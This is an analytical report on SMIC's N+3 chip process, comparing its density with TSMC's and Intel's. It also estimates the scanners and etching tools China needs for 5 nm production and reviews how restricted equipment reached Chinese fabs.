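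N+3 looks better than N6 in one respect, the shape of its fins. They are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. A taller fin carries more current and a narrower one lets the gate switch it off more completely, but tall, narrow fins are also more fragile and harder to make evenly. Both figures come from a handful of slices, so the ratio between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

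The fins also show how far SMIC has pushed its immersion scanners. The fin spacing was ambiguous from the processor cores alone, but when Ahmad and Wagner included the fins in the memory cells, both patterns fitted one grid with a pitch of about 32 nm across the whole die. The simplest way to make that grid is to print mandrels at a 128 nm pitch and divide the pitch by four. SMIC therefore appears to use SAQP at least twice on N+3, for the fins and for the M0 wires.

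### N+3 beside TSMC's 6 nm and 5 nm processes

For N5, Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* applied the same kind of density formula as Ahmad and Wagner to microscope images of Apple's A15 phone chip, so the results are comparable. For all the processes with published densities in the table below, the arithmetic reduces to

density ≈ 1,474,000 / (cell height × gate pitch)

with both dimensions in nanometers and the answer in MTr/mm². For N+3, 1,474,000 / (228 × 57) is 113.4.

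| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm | 51 nm |
| M0 pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | 28 nm |
| M2 pitch | about 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm | 35 nm |
| Density, MTr/mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 | 137.6 |

The N+2 density comes from applying the formula to that process's dimensions. This calculation assumes that N+2 cells are as close together as N+3 cells. If they are farther apart, the true density is lower.

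SMIC's N+3 process is about 5 percent denser than TSMC's N6. Their gate pitches are equal, so the difference comes entirely from N+3's shorter cells. The cells are shorter partly because N+3 places the gate contact over the active part of the transistor, which N6 does not. SMIC apparently reached this density without EUV, which is impressive because TSMC uses EUV for N6.

By density, SMIC's N+3 is a very good 7 nm process. N5 is 21 percent denser than N+3, which is about halfway between N7 and N5. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* also places N+3 between the 7 nm and 5 nm generations.

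N+3's gate pitch is 12 percent looser than N5's, its M2 pitch is 14 percent looser and its M0 pitch is 16 percent looser. Its fins are also farther apart, at about 32 nm instead of 28 nm. SMIC would have to tighten all of these to match N5's dimensions, but the projected N+4 process would reach N5's density without tightening them all.

WikiChip's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* appears to overstate N5's density, which makes SMIC look much further behind. It estimated 171.3 MTr/mm² from a gate pitch of about 48 nm before any N5 chips were on sale, but Angstronomics measured a gate pitch of 51 nm and cells taller than the estimate requires. Compared with WikiChip's estimate, N+3 would be 34 percent less dense than N5 instead of 18 percent.

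Apple's first N5 phone chip, the A14, has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm², or 134 million per square millimeter. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* calculated that this was only 78 percent of the theoretical density, when Apple had usually managed more than 90 percent. The A14 reaches 97 percent of the measured density of 137.6 million, so an early estimate that was too high would explain most of the shortfall. The A14 figure still shouldn't be compared with N+3's 113.4 million, because it is an average over a whole chip, including its caches.

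Designers were able to use N+3's calculated density in a real chip, which isn't always possible. Based on the dimensions of the two processes, a circuit should take up 18 percent less area on N+3 than on N+2. The middle-sized processor core in the Kirin 9030 takes up about 22 percent less area than its predecessor in the Kirin 9020, which has almost the same architecture. Better layout probably accounts for the additional reduction.

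Cache memory on N+3 is about 19 percent smaller than on N+2, but N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7 nm process. Based on a larger type of cell that they measured, Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest memory cell is about the size of those on Samsung's 7 nm process and slightly smaller than those on TSMC's N7 and N6. That estimate gives no reason to move N+3 out of the 7 nm class.

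### Why tighter wires than Intel's don't make N+3 better

Wire pitch alone does not determine which process is better. N+3's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in the Panther Lake processors that Intel makes on 18A. TSMC's N5, which is several years older than 18A, has an even tighter pitch of 28 nm.

Ahmad and Wagner also note that Intel's 18A process supports a 32 nm wire pitch. The Panther Lake chips Intel is shipping use 36 nm because so much of the design consists of high-performance cells, which are larger and faster. The often-quoted 38 percent density gap is between N+3 and 18A's densest cells. N+3 is still 31 percent less dense than 18A's high-performance cells, which reach about 164 MTr/mm².

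Intel can space its wires farther apart because it delivers power from the back of the wafer. On N+3, the power lines run through M0 along the edges of each row of cells. They are 55 nm wide, more than twice the width of the signal wires, because a thin power line would lose too much voltage. They take up nearly a quarter of each 228 nm row, leaving the rest for five signal wires.

Narrower wires have higher resistance, which slows signals and wastes energy. In the microscope images, N+3's M0 trenches taper toward the bottom more than those in the more widely spaced layers above. SMIC probably intends some of the taper, because it helps copper fill the trenches without gaps, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to the trenches' tight pitch and deep, narrow shape.

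M2, which connects one cell to another, does more than M0 to limit how tightly designers can pack a whole block. The M2 pitch on N+3 is 40 nm, no tighter than on N6.

N+3 and 18A also use different transistors, which a comparison of wire pitch would not show. N+3 uses fins, where the gate touches the channel on three sides. Shilov points out that 18A has gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. This gives better control over the current and helps explain why 18A is much more efficient.

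### How much of the speed gap comes from the process?

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the flagship Android phone chips of three years earlier, but it is further behind in efficiency. Its fastest core, the prime core, draws 4.5 W. One of Apple's efficiency cores, the small ones meant for light work, is 20 percent faster at integer arithmetic and draws 1 W, so it does about 5.4 times as much work per watt.

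SMIC is only partly responsible for this, because Apple has better core designs as well as a better process. Comparing the same core made on N+3 and N5 would isolate the effect of the process, but no such pair of chips is public. We can instead split a core's speed into the work it does in each clock cycle, which depends mostly on design, and the number of cycles per second, which at a given power depends more on the process.

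Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop chip made on N5, is the best comparison for this purpose. Its fast core is 57 percent faster than the Kirin's prime core at a similar 4.5 W. It does 35 percent more work per cycle, so its clock speed is about 16 percent higher (1.57 / 1.35). By this rough estimate, design accounts for about two-thirds of the speed gap.

That probably understates the effect of the process. A core that does more in each cycle needs more transistors and usually uses more power per cycle, yet Apple's core also runs faster on the same power. A denser process gives designers room for wider cores and larger caches, and a more efficient one lets these run at a lower voltage. Still, Huawei's core would be slower than Apple's even if TSMC made it.

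The newest rivals are much further ahead. Apple's M5 core is 2.7 times as fast as the Kirin's, and the C1 Ultra, from the British design company Arm, is twice as fast. Per cycle, they lead by 60 and 45 percent. Both companies have had years to improve their designs since the M1, and their chips use newer processes than N5, so these gaps are even weaker evidence about N+3 itself.

Comparing the Kirin 9030 with its N+2 predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of the process either, because Huawei also changed the core designs. The middle cores became 17 percent faster per cycle, which smaller transistors alone can't explain. Their power rose by more than their speed, making them 7 percent less efficient at integer work, though they became 16 percent more efficient at floating-point work. The smallest cores became 45 percent more efficient at integer work. Neither type of core could hold its rated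 top speed in testing, which may be due to heat, power or stability.

N+3's benefit is easiest to see in the graphics processor. Each of its computing units shrank by about 28 percent, so Huawei fit six instead of four while enlarging the whole graphics block by only about 10 percent. Fifty percent more units at an 11 percent higher clock speed should give about 67 percent more performance, and the chip gained 70 to 79 percent in two benchmarks. Qualcomm's and MediaTek's current flagship chips are still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast.

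N+3 has therefore not produced a phone chip that performs like a 5 nm one. But performance is weaker evidence about the process than density and pitch are, because it also depends heavily on Huawei's designs.

### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei's newest processor, which stacks two dies, shows that performance can improve while the process stays the same. Huawei attributes the gains to the stacked design rather than conventional transistor shrinking, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026).

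The first two teardowns support this, since neither found a process newer than N+3, but their evidence is weaker than that from the Kirin 9030 teardowns. IT之家 relies on a social media user who identified the processes from die shots. Bùi reports on a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory slice the chip open. Bùi also equates N+2, which appears to be the cache die's process, with TSMC's N6, but the measured dimensions make N+2 about 14 percent less dense.

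Huawei says the chip uses 66 percent less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro for AI work, 58 percent less for graphics and 41 percent less in the fast processor cores, all at equal performance (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). Huawei's speed figures are less useful here. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) relays Huawei's claim of a 24 percent gain in single-core speed over a phone using the Kirin 9020, so the gain includes the move from N+2 to N+3 as well as the stacking.

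If the 41 percent saving applied to the prime core at full speed, its power would fall from 4.5 W to about 2.7 W, and Apple's efficiency core would do about 3.2 times as much work per watt as the prime core, instead of 5.4 times. IT之家 reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimates the new chip cuts Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone processors from about four years to about three. Huawei seems to have gained that year without any improvement in SMIC's transistors.

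## How many tools a 5-nanometer line needs and how many China has bought

A modest 5 nm line needs only about twenty immersion scanners, and China already has several hundred. Extra scanners let a fab process more wafers and expose each wafer more times, which is much of what multi-patterning requires. But they can't print a finer line in a single exposure and do very little to improve alignment, so they can't fully replace the newer scanners that Chinese fabs can no longer legally buy.

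### What China has bought

Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers $38 billion for machines and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 39 percent of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue. Tokyo Electron got 44 percent of its revenue from China, and ASML and Applied Materials got 36 percent each, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025).

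These totals cover tools for every kind of chip, including memory and cheap older logic, so they are only a loose guide to 5 nm. The scanner figures are more useful. This is China's share of the machines ASML sold each year, by number of units, from the committee's data:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners, for coarser layers | 36% | 52% | 64% |
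| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, so about 247 went to China. The committee doesn't give a count for immersion scanners, but ASML sells roughly 130 in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Seventy percent of that is about 90 machines.

China was buying more scanners than ever, but it was shifting to less accurate models. Its orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero because of the export restrictions.

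China's spending on ASML machines fell by roughly a tenth in 2025, from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion, and its share of the company's machine sales fell from 41 percent to 33 percent. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows sales of DUV machines of all types falling from 374 to 279, though revenue from immersion scanners rose by €0.6 billion and the DUV business in China was stronger than the company had expected. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. If China's immersion purchases fell in proportion to its total spending, it bought about another 80 scanners in 2025.

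China is probably spending around a sixth less on ASML machines in 2026 than it did in 2025, a much smaller fall than its share of ASML's sales would suggest. China should provide about 20 percent of machine sales for the year, and it provided only 14 percent of sales in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Revenue from mainland China then more than doubled in the third quarter, as 中财网's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026) reports, and ASML now expects total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year. If machines make up three-quarters of that, as they did in 2025, a 20 percent share would be worth about €6.7 billion.

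### Was it stockpiling?

The House committee's leaders described the purchases as stockpiling, but some toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, which freed up machines for Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. ASML likewise says it had "underserved" the Chinese market before 2022, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

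The timing fits both explanations. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The Dutch licensing rule for newer immersion scanners took effect in September 2023. Other customers had pulled back, so a backlog would have cleared at about that time, and buyers who expected a ban would have wanted their machines as early as possible. The near-tripling of orders for the NXT:1980i in 2024 is harder to explain by a backlog, assuming the committee means new orders and not just deliveries.

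Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has ruled out stockpiling, saying the machines ASML ships "are actually in a chips factory" (quoted in Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*). This is a good argument that scanners aren't sitting in warehouses, but a fab can also install a machine long before it needs it.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not have bought the supporting equipment yet, so the machines might not form production lines this year. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* assumes these are advanced tools, though Zhao didn't identify them. Buying early makes sense for a company that expects tighter export rules, even if the machines sit idle for a year.

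### How many scanners a line needs

The number of scanners depends on how many exposures a fab has to make each month and how many one machine can deliver:

scanners = (wafers per month × immersion exposures per wafer) / (wafers per hour × hours per month × effective use)

Effective use is the share of a scanner's rated output that the fab actually gets, after maintenance, setup, repeated exposures and waiting. Take a line that starts 30,000 wafers a month and gives each one 50 immersion exposures, on scanners rated at 275 wafers an hour, running 720 hours a month at 60 percent effective use:

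30,000 × 50 / (275 × 720 × 0.6) = 1,500,000 / 118,800 = 12.6

The fab would need 13 scanners. All five inputs are assumptions, but there is some evidence with which to check three of them.

The 60 percent figure is well supported. ASML lists a record output of 4,600 wafers a day for its NXT:2000i, and the calculation assumes 3,960, which is 14 percent lower. That rate is reasonable for a well-run fab, though perhaps high for one that has trouble getting spare parts.

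The speed of 275 wafers an hour is meant to represent the older models that China can still buy. ASML's current flagship immersion scanners process 330 an hour, which would reduce the number of scanners needed only slightly, from 13 to 11.

The number of exposures matters much more, and 50 is probably too low. For the 5 nm design in the 2023 CSTIC paper, Chen estimated around 80 masks for the multi-patterned layers alone, and each mask means another exposure. Layers that need only one immersion exposure would add to that. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison for 7 nm in which a DUV-only process needs about 19 spacer-based masks, against about 10 for a process with EUV. That count stops at the second metal layer, so it can't be used directly in the formula, but it gives an idea of how many masks EUV saves.

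With the line still at 30,000 wafers a month and the scanners at 275 wafers an hour, the results are:

| Exposures per wafer | 40% effective use | 60% effective use | 70% effective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (assumed, with mask-saving methods) | 19 scanners | 13 | 11 |
| 80 (Chen's estimate) | 31 | 21 | 18 |
| 100 (assumed, with single-exposure layers) | 38 | 26 | 22 |

The most reasonable estimate is that a 5-nanometer line needs 21 immersion scanners, though a badly run line with a wasteful process could need nearly twice as many. Both numbers are well below the 90 or so that China bought in 2024.

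Immersion scanners are also fairly cheap by industry standards. @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, values the roughly 350 in China at more than $25 billion, or about $71 million each. At that price, 21 scanners would cost about $1.5 billion, while an advanced fab can cost tens of billions.

### The scanners already in China

The purchase records roughly support the estimate of 350. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. That figure almost certainly covers only immersion scanners, since ASML sold China about 247 lithography machines of all types in 2024 alone. Adding 80 for 2025 brings the total to 260. Reaching 350 would require another 90 that arrived before 2021 or during 2026, which is plausible.

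A much bigger number also circulates, but it is a poor guide to China's capacity for 5 nm. In November 2023, ASML's head in China said that the company had almost 1,400 machines installed there, according to TMTPost (2023). Shilov notes in *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* that this total included measuring machines as well as scanners. Most of the 1,400 may be no use for advanced chips, according to Liang in *Approximately 1,400 ASML equipment installed in China*.

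A line with 21 scanners would use 6 percent of a fleet of 350, but other fabs are using those scanners. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, should reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and it relies on immersion multi-patterning because it has no EUV either. Assuming each wafer needs 20 immersion exposures, CXMT alone would need 59 scanners at that volume.

Logic chips at 28 nm also need immersion scanners, and the foundries making these chips have little spare capacity. SMIC was running close to full capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and Hua Hong was at 102.8 percent, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). Moving scanners to a 5 nm line would therefore reduce output of chips that already sell well. The government could make foundries move 20 scanners without doing much damage, but it couldn't do the same with 200.

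Moving them to SMIC's advanced fabs could also count as diversion, though some Chinese fabs appear to have obtained tools through undeclared affiliates.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the more accurate scanners in China, the NXT:2000i and later models, but purchase figures set a rough upper limit. China could no longer get these models in 2024, so nearly all of the 90 or so machines it bought that year must have been older ones. That leaves about 90 machines bought from 2021 to 2023. Some of these were NXT:1980i machines, so the number of newer ones must be lower, and some of the newer ones probably went to memory makers. A few more may have arrived before 2021.

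China therefore probably has enough of the better scanners for one 5 nm line of 30,000 wafers a month. A line of 100,000 wafers a month would need 68 scanners at 80 exposures per wafer, and SMIC probably could not gather that many of the better ones.

### Why some scanners won't do

ASML's advanced immersion scanners can all print the same minimum pitch, so overlay determines which ones are usable. The finest wires in the projected N+4 process have a pitch of 32.5 nm. A cut in one of those wires can be off-center by about 8 nm, a quarter of the pitch, before it damages the next wire. If errors in the size of the cut take up 3 nm of that, 5 nm is left for alignment.

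An older scanner with an overlay error of 1.6 nm per alignment would be off by a total of 3.2 nm after four successive alignments, which is acceptable. At 2.5 nm per alignment, the total is 5 nm, which leaves no margin. At 4 nm, the total is 8 nm, and a large share of the chips would fail. A fab with ten such scanners would ruin ten times as many wafers as a fab with one, because adding scanners doesn't reduce the error of each.

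A scanner's overlay also depends on whether the same machine printed the layer beneath. Every lens and stage distorts the pattern slightly in its own way, and much of that distortion cancels out only when one machine prints both layers. ASML advertises better "cross-matching" between machines as an improvement in the NXT:2000i. Heise online puts the overlay of ASML's newest immersion scanner below 1 nm, while Tom's Hardware gives 2.5 nm for ASML's flagship immersion tools, probably because the larger figure is for layers printed on two different machines.

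A fab can avoid the mismatch by sending each wafer back to the same scanner for all its critical layers, but wafers then queue for one machine while another stands idle. If this reduced effective use from 60 to 40 percent, the line in the example would need 31 scanners instead of 21. The ten extra scanners would improve alignment somewhat, but adding scanners could not make the line more accurate than a single machine working alone.

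Upgrades could help more. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, any scanner in its NXT series can be "upgraded to the latest technology" with packages the company sells. An NXT:1980i in a Chinese fab may therefore have better overlay than when it left the factory. But an upgrade requires ASML's parts, software and engineers, all of which export rules can block.

ASML doubts that its immersion machines can make 5 nm chips commercially. It told the House committee that work at 3 to 5 nm was possible only with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable." ASML has a good reason to play down what its exports can do, but it is right that a fab needs the deposition and etching equipment too, however many scanners it has.

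### Etching, deposition and inspection

SAQP moves much of the work from the scanner to etching and deposition machines. Turning one printed line into four takes five etches. The cuts take at least one more, and transferring the finished pattern into the chip takes another, for a total of at least seven. The process also needs two spacer films. A layer that an EUV scanner prints directly can need only one etch and no spacers.

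The projected N+4 process would probably use SAQP on four layers: the fins, M0, M1 and M2. At 30,000 wafers a month, these layers would need 840,000 etches instead of 120,000. If an etching chamber handles 15 wafers an hour at 70 percent effective use, it performs 7,560 etches a month, and the fab needs 112 chambers for these layers instead of 16. At five chambers per machine, it needs 23 machines instead of 4.

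The chamber speed and the number of chambers per machine are assumptions, but the sevenfold difference comes from the process. The difference may be slightly too high, since a fab can sometimes do two etches in one visit to a chamber. It leaves out the 240,000 spacer films a month, which have to be extremely even and are slow to deposit.

Inspection grows too, because each added exposure is another alignment to check. Fabs measure only a sample of their wafers, so the number of measuring machines rises more slowly than the number of exposures. But a fab working with thin margins should measure more wafers, because its engineers use the measurements to detect scanners slowly drifting out of alignment.

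Chinese companies are strongest in the tools that SAQP uses most. Domestic machines accounted for more than 40 percent of Chinese spending on etching and deposition tools in 2025, compared with 25 percent for measurement and 18 percent for lithography, according to industry association figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Most of the spending on domestic lithography machines was for older chips and packaging. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, became the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales that year, ahead of KLA. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

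These percentages are uncertain. The association puts the domestic share of all equipment purchases at 35 percent in 2025, while Huatai Securities, in the Caixin Global report, put it at 21 percent in the second quarter and expected 23 percent for the year. They are probably counting different things. Both figures cover tools for all kinds of chips, so they are weak evidence of whether a Chinese etching machine can shape spacers at 5 nm dimensions. Sources agree more about the weak spots, which Minsheng Securities lists as lithography, ion implantation and measurement.

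Coating and developing machines are a less obvious problem. Each scanner needs one that matches it closely, so customers usually buy the two together. Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for these machines in 2022. Its Chinese rival, Kingsemi, has reached 28 nm and is working toward 14 nm. A fab that obtains an extra scanner will therefore usually need another Japanese machine too.

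A production line can make only as many wafers as its most limited type of tool can handle. If SMIC has 21 good scanners but only enough measuring tools for half of the planned wafers, the extra scanners don't increase output. Zhao's remark about equipment waiting for its supporting tools suggests that SMIC already has this problem somewhere. Estimates of Chinese capacity that start from the number of scanners may therefore be too high.

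### Paying for a poor yield

A fab can make up for random defects by processing more wafers, but that takes more scanners. For 400 mm² AI dies, if defects rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per square centimeter, a fab has to process about five times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, or 150,000 a month instead of 30,000. At 80 exposures per wafer, the number of scanners needed rises from 21 to 101, and their cost from about $1.5 billion to about $7.2 billion.

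Lithography has accounted for nearly 25 percent of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. At that ratio, all the tools for the 150,000-wafer fab, including the scanners, would cost about $29 billion, or about three-quarters of what China paid the five toolmakers in 2024. Multi-patterning would probably push the figure higher because it needs so many etching machines. The government could find the money, but it would have more difficulty getting 101 sufficiently accurate scanners.

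SMIC may need far fewer scanners than this. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, roughly double the level at TSMC's N5 and N6. Most published yield estimates imply a much higher defect density. If SMIC could achieve 0.14 at 5 nm, it would need only about 35,000 wafers and 24 scanners to equal the output of the 30,000-wafer fab.

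The difference between 24 and 101 scanners comes entirely from the defect density, which isn't publicly known for 5 nm. The AI Futures Project thinks SMIC hasn't reached a workable yield at 5 nm.

Extra wafers are no help if misalignment ruins nearly every chip, because five times as many wafers will produce five times almost nothing.

### China's advanced capacity in 2026

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can already process differ by a factor of more than two:

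| Estimate | Wafers per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, February 2026 | Below 20,000 | 7 nm and 5 nm class |
| SemiAnalysis, for 2025 | About 50,000 | SMIC's advanced processes |
| UBS, for 2025 | 30,000–50,000 | Several "advanced" fabs |

Part of the gap comes from definitions. American export rules treat 14 nm as advanced, so a count of advanced wafers may include much more than 7 nm production. Tom's Hardware takes the UBS range as existing capacity for chips at 28 nm and below, but the bank's note refers to "combined capacity expansion," which could mean capacity added during the year. For 7 nm alone, 20,000 to 50,000 wafers seems reasonable. The scanner count can't narrow that range, because even 50,000 wafers with 50 exposures each would need only 22 machines.

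All of these wafers are probably 7 nm class, however they are labeled, because no laboratory has yet found a 5 nm chip from SMIC in a product.

SMIC's capacity for advanced chips is small compared with both its total capacity and the world's advanced capacity. SMIC could process the equivalent of 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has 2.25 times the area, so that equals about 488,000 12-inch wafers. Advanced chips would account for 4 to 10 percent of those. World capacity at 7 nm and below was 850,000 wafers a month in 2024, according to SMM, citing the industry association SEMI. The House committee also found that China's advanced logic capacity had grown only a little since 2020, unlike its capacity for older chips.

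China's official targets are much larger. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), China wants to process 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm within one to two years, and some of Nikkei's sources say it wants to add another 500,000 by 2030. UBS had heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, again for a loosely defined "advanced" category.

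SMIC can't reach even the 100,000 target on its own soon. It expected to add capacity for about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month during 2026, though much of that may be for older chips. It added about 8,000 in the second quarter. The expansion is already expensive, with depreciation costs due to rise 30 percent this year, according to The Manila Times' *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand* (2026). Companies with little or no experience of advanced production would have to supply the rest of the target. Hua Hong is moving into advanced production with technical help from Huawei, and two Huawei-linked firms, Pengxinwei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines.

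Moving to 5 nm would make the targets harder to reach. If a wafer takes 50 immersion exposures at 7 nm and 80 at 5 nm, scanners that can process 50,000 wafers at 7 nm can process only about 31,000 at 5 nm. Each 5 nm wafer would hold about 22 percent more transistors than an N+3 wafer, but the fab's total transistor output would still fall by about 24 percent, even with no loss of yield. The fall would be smaller if N+3 already needs more than 50 exposures, as it may well do. Still, a country that is short of scanners and wants as much computing power as possible has a good reason to stay at 7 nm, unless the new chips are efficient enough to make up for the lost volume.

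China has enough scanners to reach the target of 100,000 wafers a month, which would take 43 machines at 7 nm or 68 at 5 nm, if the government is willing to take some from other uses and enough of them are accurate. Meeting the 2030 target would mean adding another 500,000 wafers a month, which would take 211 more scanners at 7 nm or 337 at 5 nm. China bought perhaps 80 in 2025, so it would have to keep buying at that rate for roughly three to four years and leave none for its memory makers. If the United States and its allies ban the sale of immersion scanners to the whole country, China would need domestically made machines, which are still being tested.

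## How restricted tools have reached advanced Chinese fabs

Most of the foreign tools in China's advanced fabs probably got there legally. In the best-documented violation, Applied Materials supplied SMIC with American equipment without a license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) penalized the company for it. The case involved about $126 million of goods, or a third of one percent of what China paid the five toolmakers in 2024.

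Far larger sales, which were lawful, went to Chinese companies that had ties to SMIC or Huawei but weren't yet on the Entity List. Some of those tools may since have moved to advanced production lines, but the evidence for that is mainly ownership records, satellite images and brief official statements.

### Licensed and lawful sales

SMIC already had a lot of American equipment when the United States restricted exports to the company. Between 2016 and 2020, it bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. Most of the tools needed no license, and many are still running.

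BIS then licensed many more sales to SMIC. The House Select Committee on the CCP thinks these sales very likely didn't include advanced tools, but a new tool at one of SMIC's older fabs can free a more capable machine for an advanced line.

American companies could also supply restricted fabs from factories abroad. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), gives the example of an etching chamber that Lam Research makes for the newest kind of transistor. Lam couldn't ship the chamber to China from the United States, but it could legally sell it from its Malaysian factory to an advanced Chinese fab, even a listed one, if no Americans took part. The American rules of December 2024 narrowed this gap by claiming jurisdiction over many tools made in Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea.

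### The fabs linked to Huawei

SwaySure, SiEn and Shenzhen Pengxinxu (PST) are the most important examples of fabs that bought foreign tools freely until the United States listed them. Their links to Huawei vary. One Shenzhen city government investment company owns SwaySure, PST, the toolmaker SiCarrier, and Pengxinwei (PXW), an advanced fab that the United States listed in 2022. Huawei had at least serious talks about investing in SiEn, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee believes that Huawei directs a network of nominally independent fabs, and Patel and colleagues write that Huawei controls it. Common ownership and close cooperation make Huawei's control plausible, but they don't prove that it decides what each fab buys or where its tools go.

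Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, 27 percent more than the year before. That would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, though it had spent almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

This estimate is the best public measure of how much Huawei's partners bought, but it is a poor guide to diversion because most of the purchases it covers were lawful at the time. The network also makes memory and aims to expand into packaging and optics, so only part of the money can have gone to advanced logic.

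Lam's sales figures make the estimate more believable. Companies already under US restrictions provided 29 percent of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share from companies that the United States had not yet restricted, but would by February 2025, rose from about 10 percent to about 52 percent. The committee's figures imply that this revenue grew from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion.

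The committee thinks Lam may have replaced restricted customers with new ones that filled the same role. It doesn't accuse Lam of breaking any law, and new fabs would have needed a lot of equipment anyway. But the shift to new customers was so large and fast that listing individual companies did little to reduce total sales.

In December 2024, BIS added SwaySure, PST and SiEn to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would contribute to Huawei's efforts to help China make its own advanced chips (*Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, 2024). BIS didn't announce that any of their tools had already gone elsewhere. It now reviews all license applications for SiEn under a presumption of denial, but it still considers applications to send less sensitive items to SwaySure and PST case by case.

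### The wafer bridge and the fab across the street

A fab can benefit from a neighboring fab's tools without moving them. Patel and colleagues report that a bridge with an automated overhead track connects two SMIC fabs. One makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List. The other officially made only older chips, so at the time it could import many tools that its neighbor couldn't.

Patel and colleagues reasonably infer that SMIC shares the tools, because its advanced fab has trouble buying equipment and the company built a bridge that joins the two buildings into one continuous cleanroom. But outsiders can't see which wafers cross the bridge, and SMIC could also use it to balance work on older chips. The bridge is therefore good evidence that SMIC can share the tools, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

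The evidence about PXW and its neighbor is thinner. In 2024 Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted startup, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pengjin's stated business is gallium nitride, a material for power and radio chips. Satellite pictures show the sites' locations and the construction, but they don't show any shared tools, and Pengjin's cleanroom wasn't finished. Patel and colleagues also point to a fab that Pensun was building next to SMIC, but chip companies often settle near one another for ordinary reasons, such as shared suppliers and local government support.

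A gallium nitride company has little use for equipment designed for 7 nm logic, so Pengjin's orders would reveal more than its address. BIS (2024) tells exporters to treat such a mismatch as a warning sign. It also warns about new customers that share managers with a listed company or want a tool designed for a company that is now listed. These warnings suggest that officials had seen such cases or expected to, but they don't indicate how common they are.

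Under the same rule, if a bridge or tunnel joins a fab to one that makes advanced chips, exporters must treat the two buildings as a single advanced facility unless BIS advises otherwise. An American company can therefore no longer rely on the second building's separate address. The rule doesn't cover Dutch or Japanese tools outside US jurisdiction, and it wouldn't treat PXW and a neighbor as one facility just because they are across the street from each other.

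### Companies that bought tools for SMIC

In December 2024 BIS also listed SMIC's research company in Shanghai and a chip technology center in Beijing, saying both had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or components that risked supporting advanced production at listed fabs. BIS did not say in the listing whether the tools reached those fabs.

In September 2025, BIS added GMC Semiconductor Technology of Wuxi and Jicun Semiconductor Technology of Shanghai to the Entity List for allegedly acquiring American chipmaking equipment for two SMIC companies in Beijing without the necessary license (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). This is the clearest official statement that Chinese intermediaries diverted tools to SMIC.

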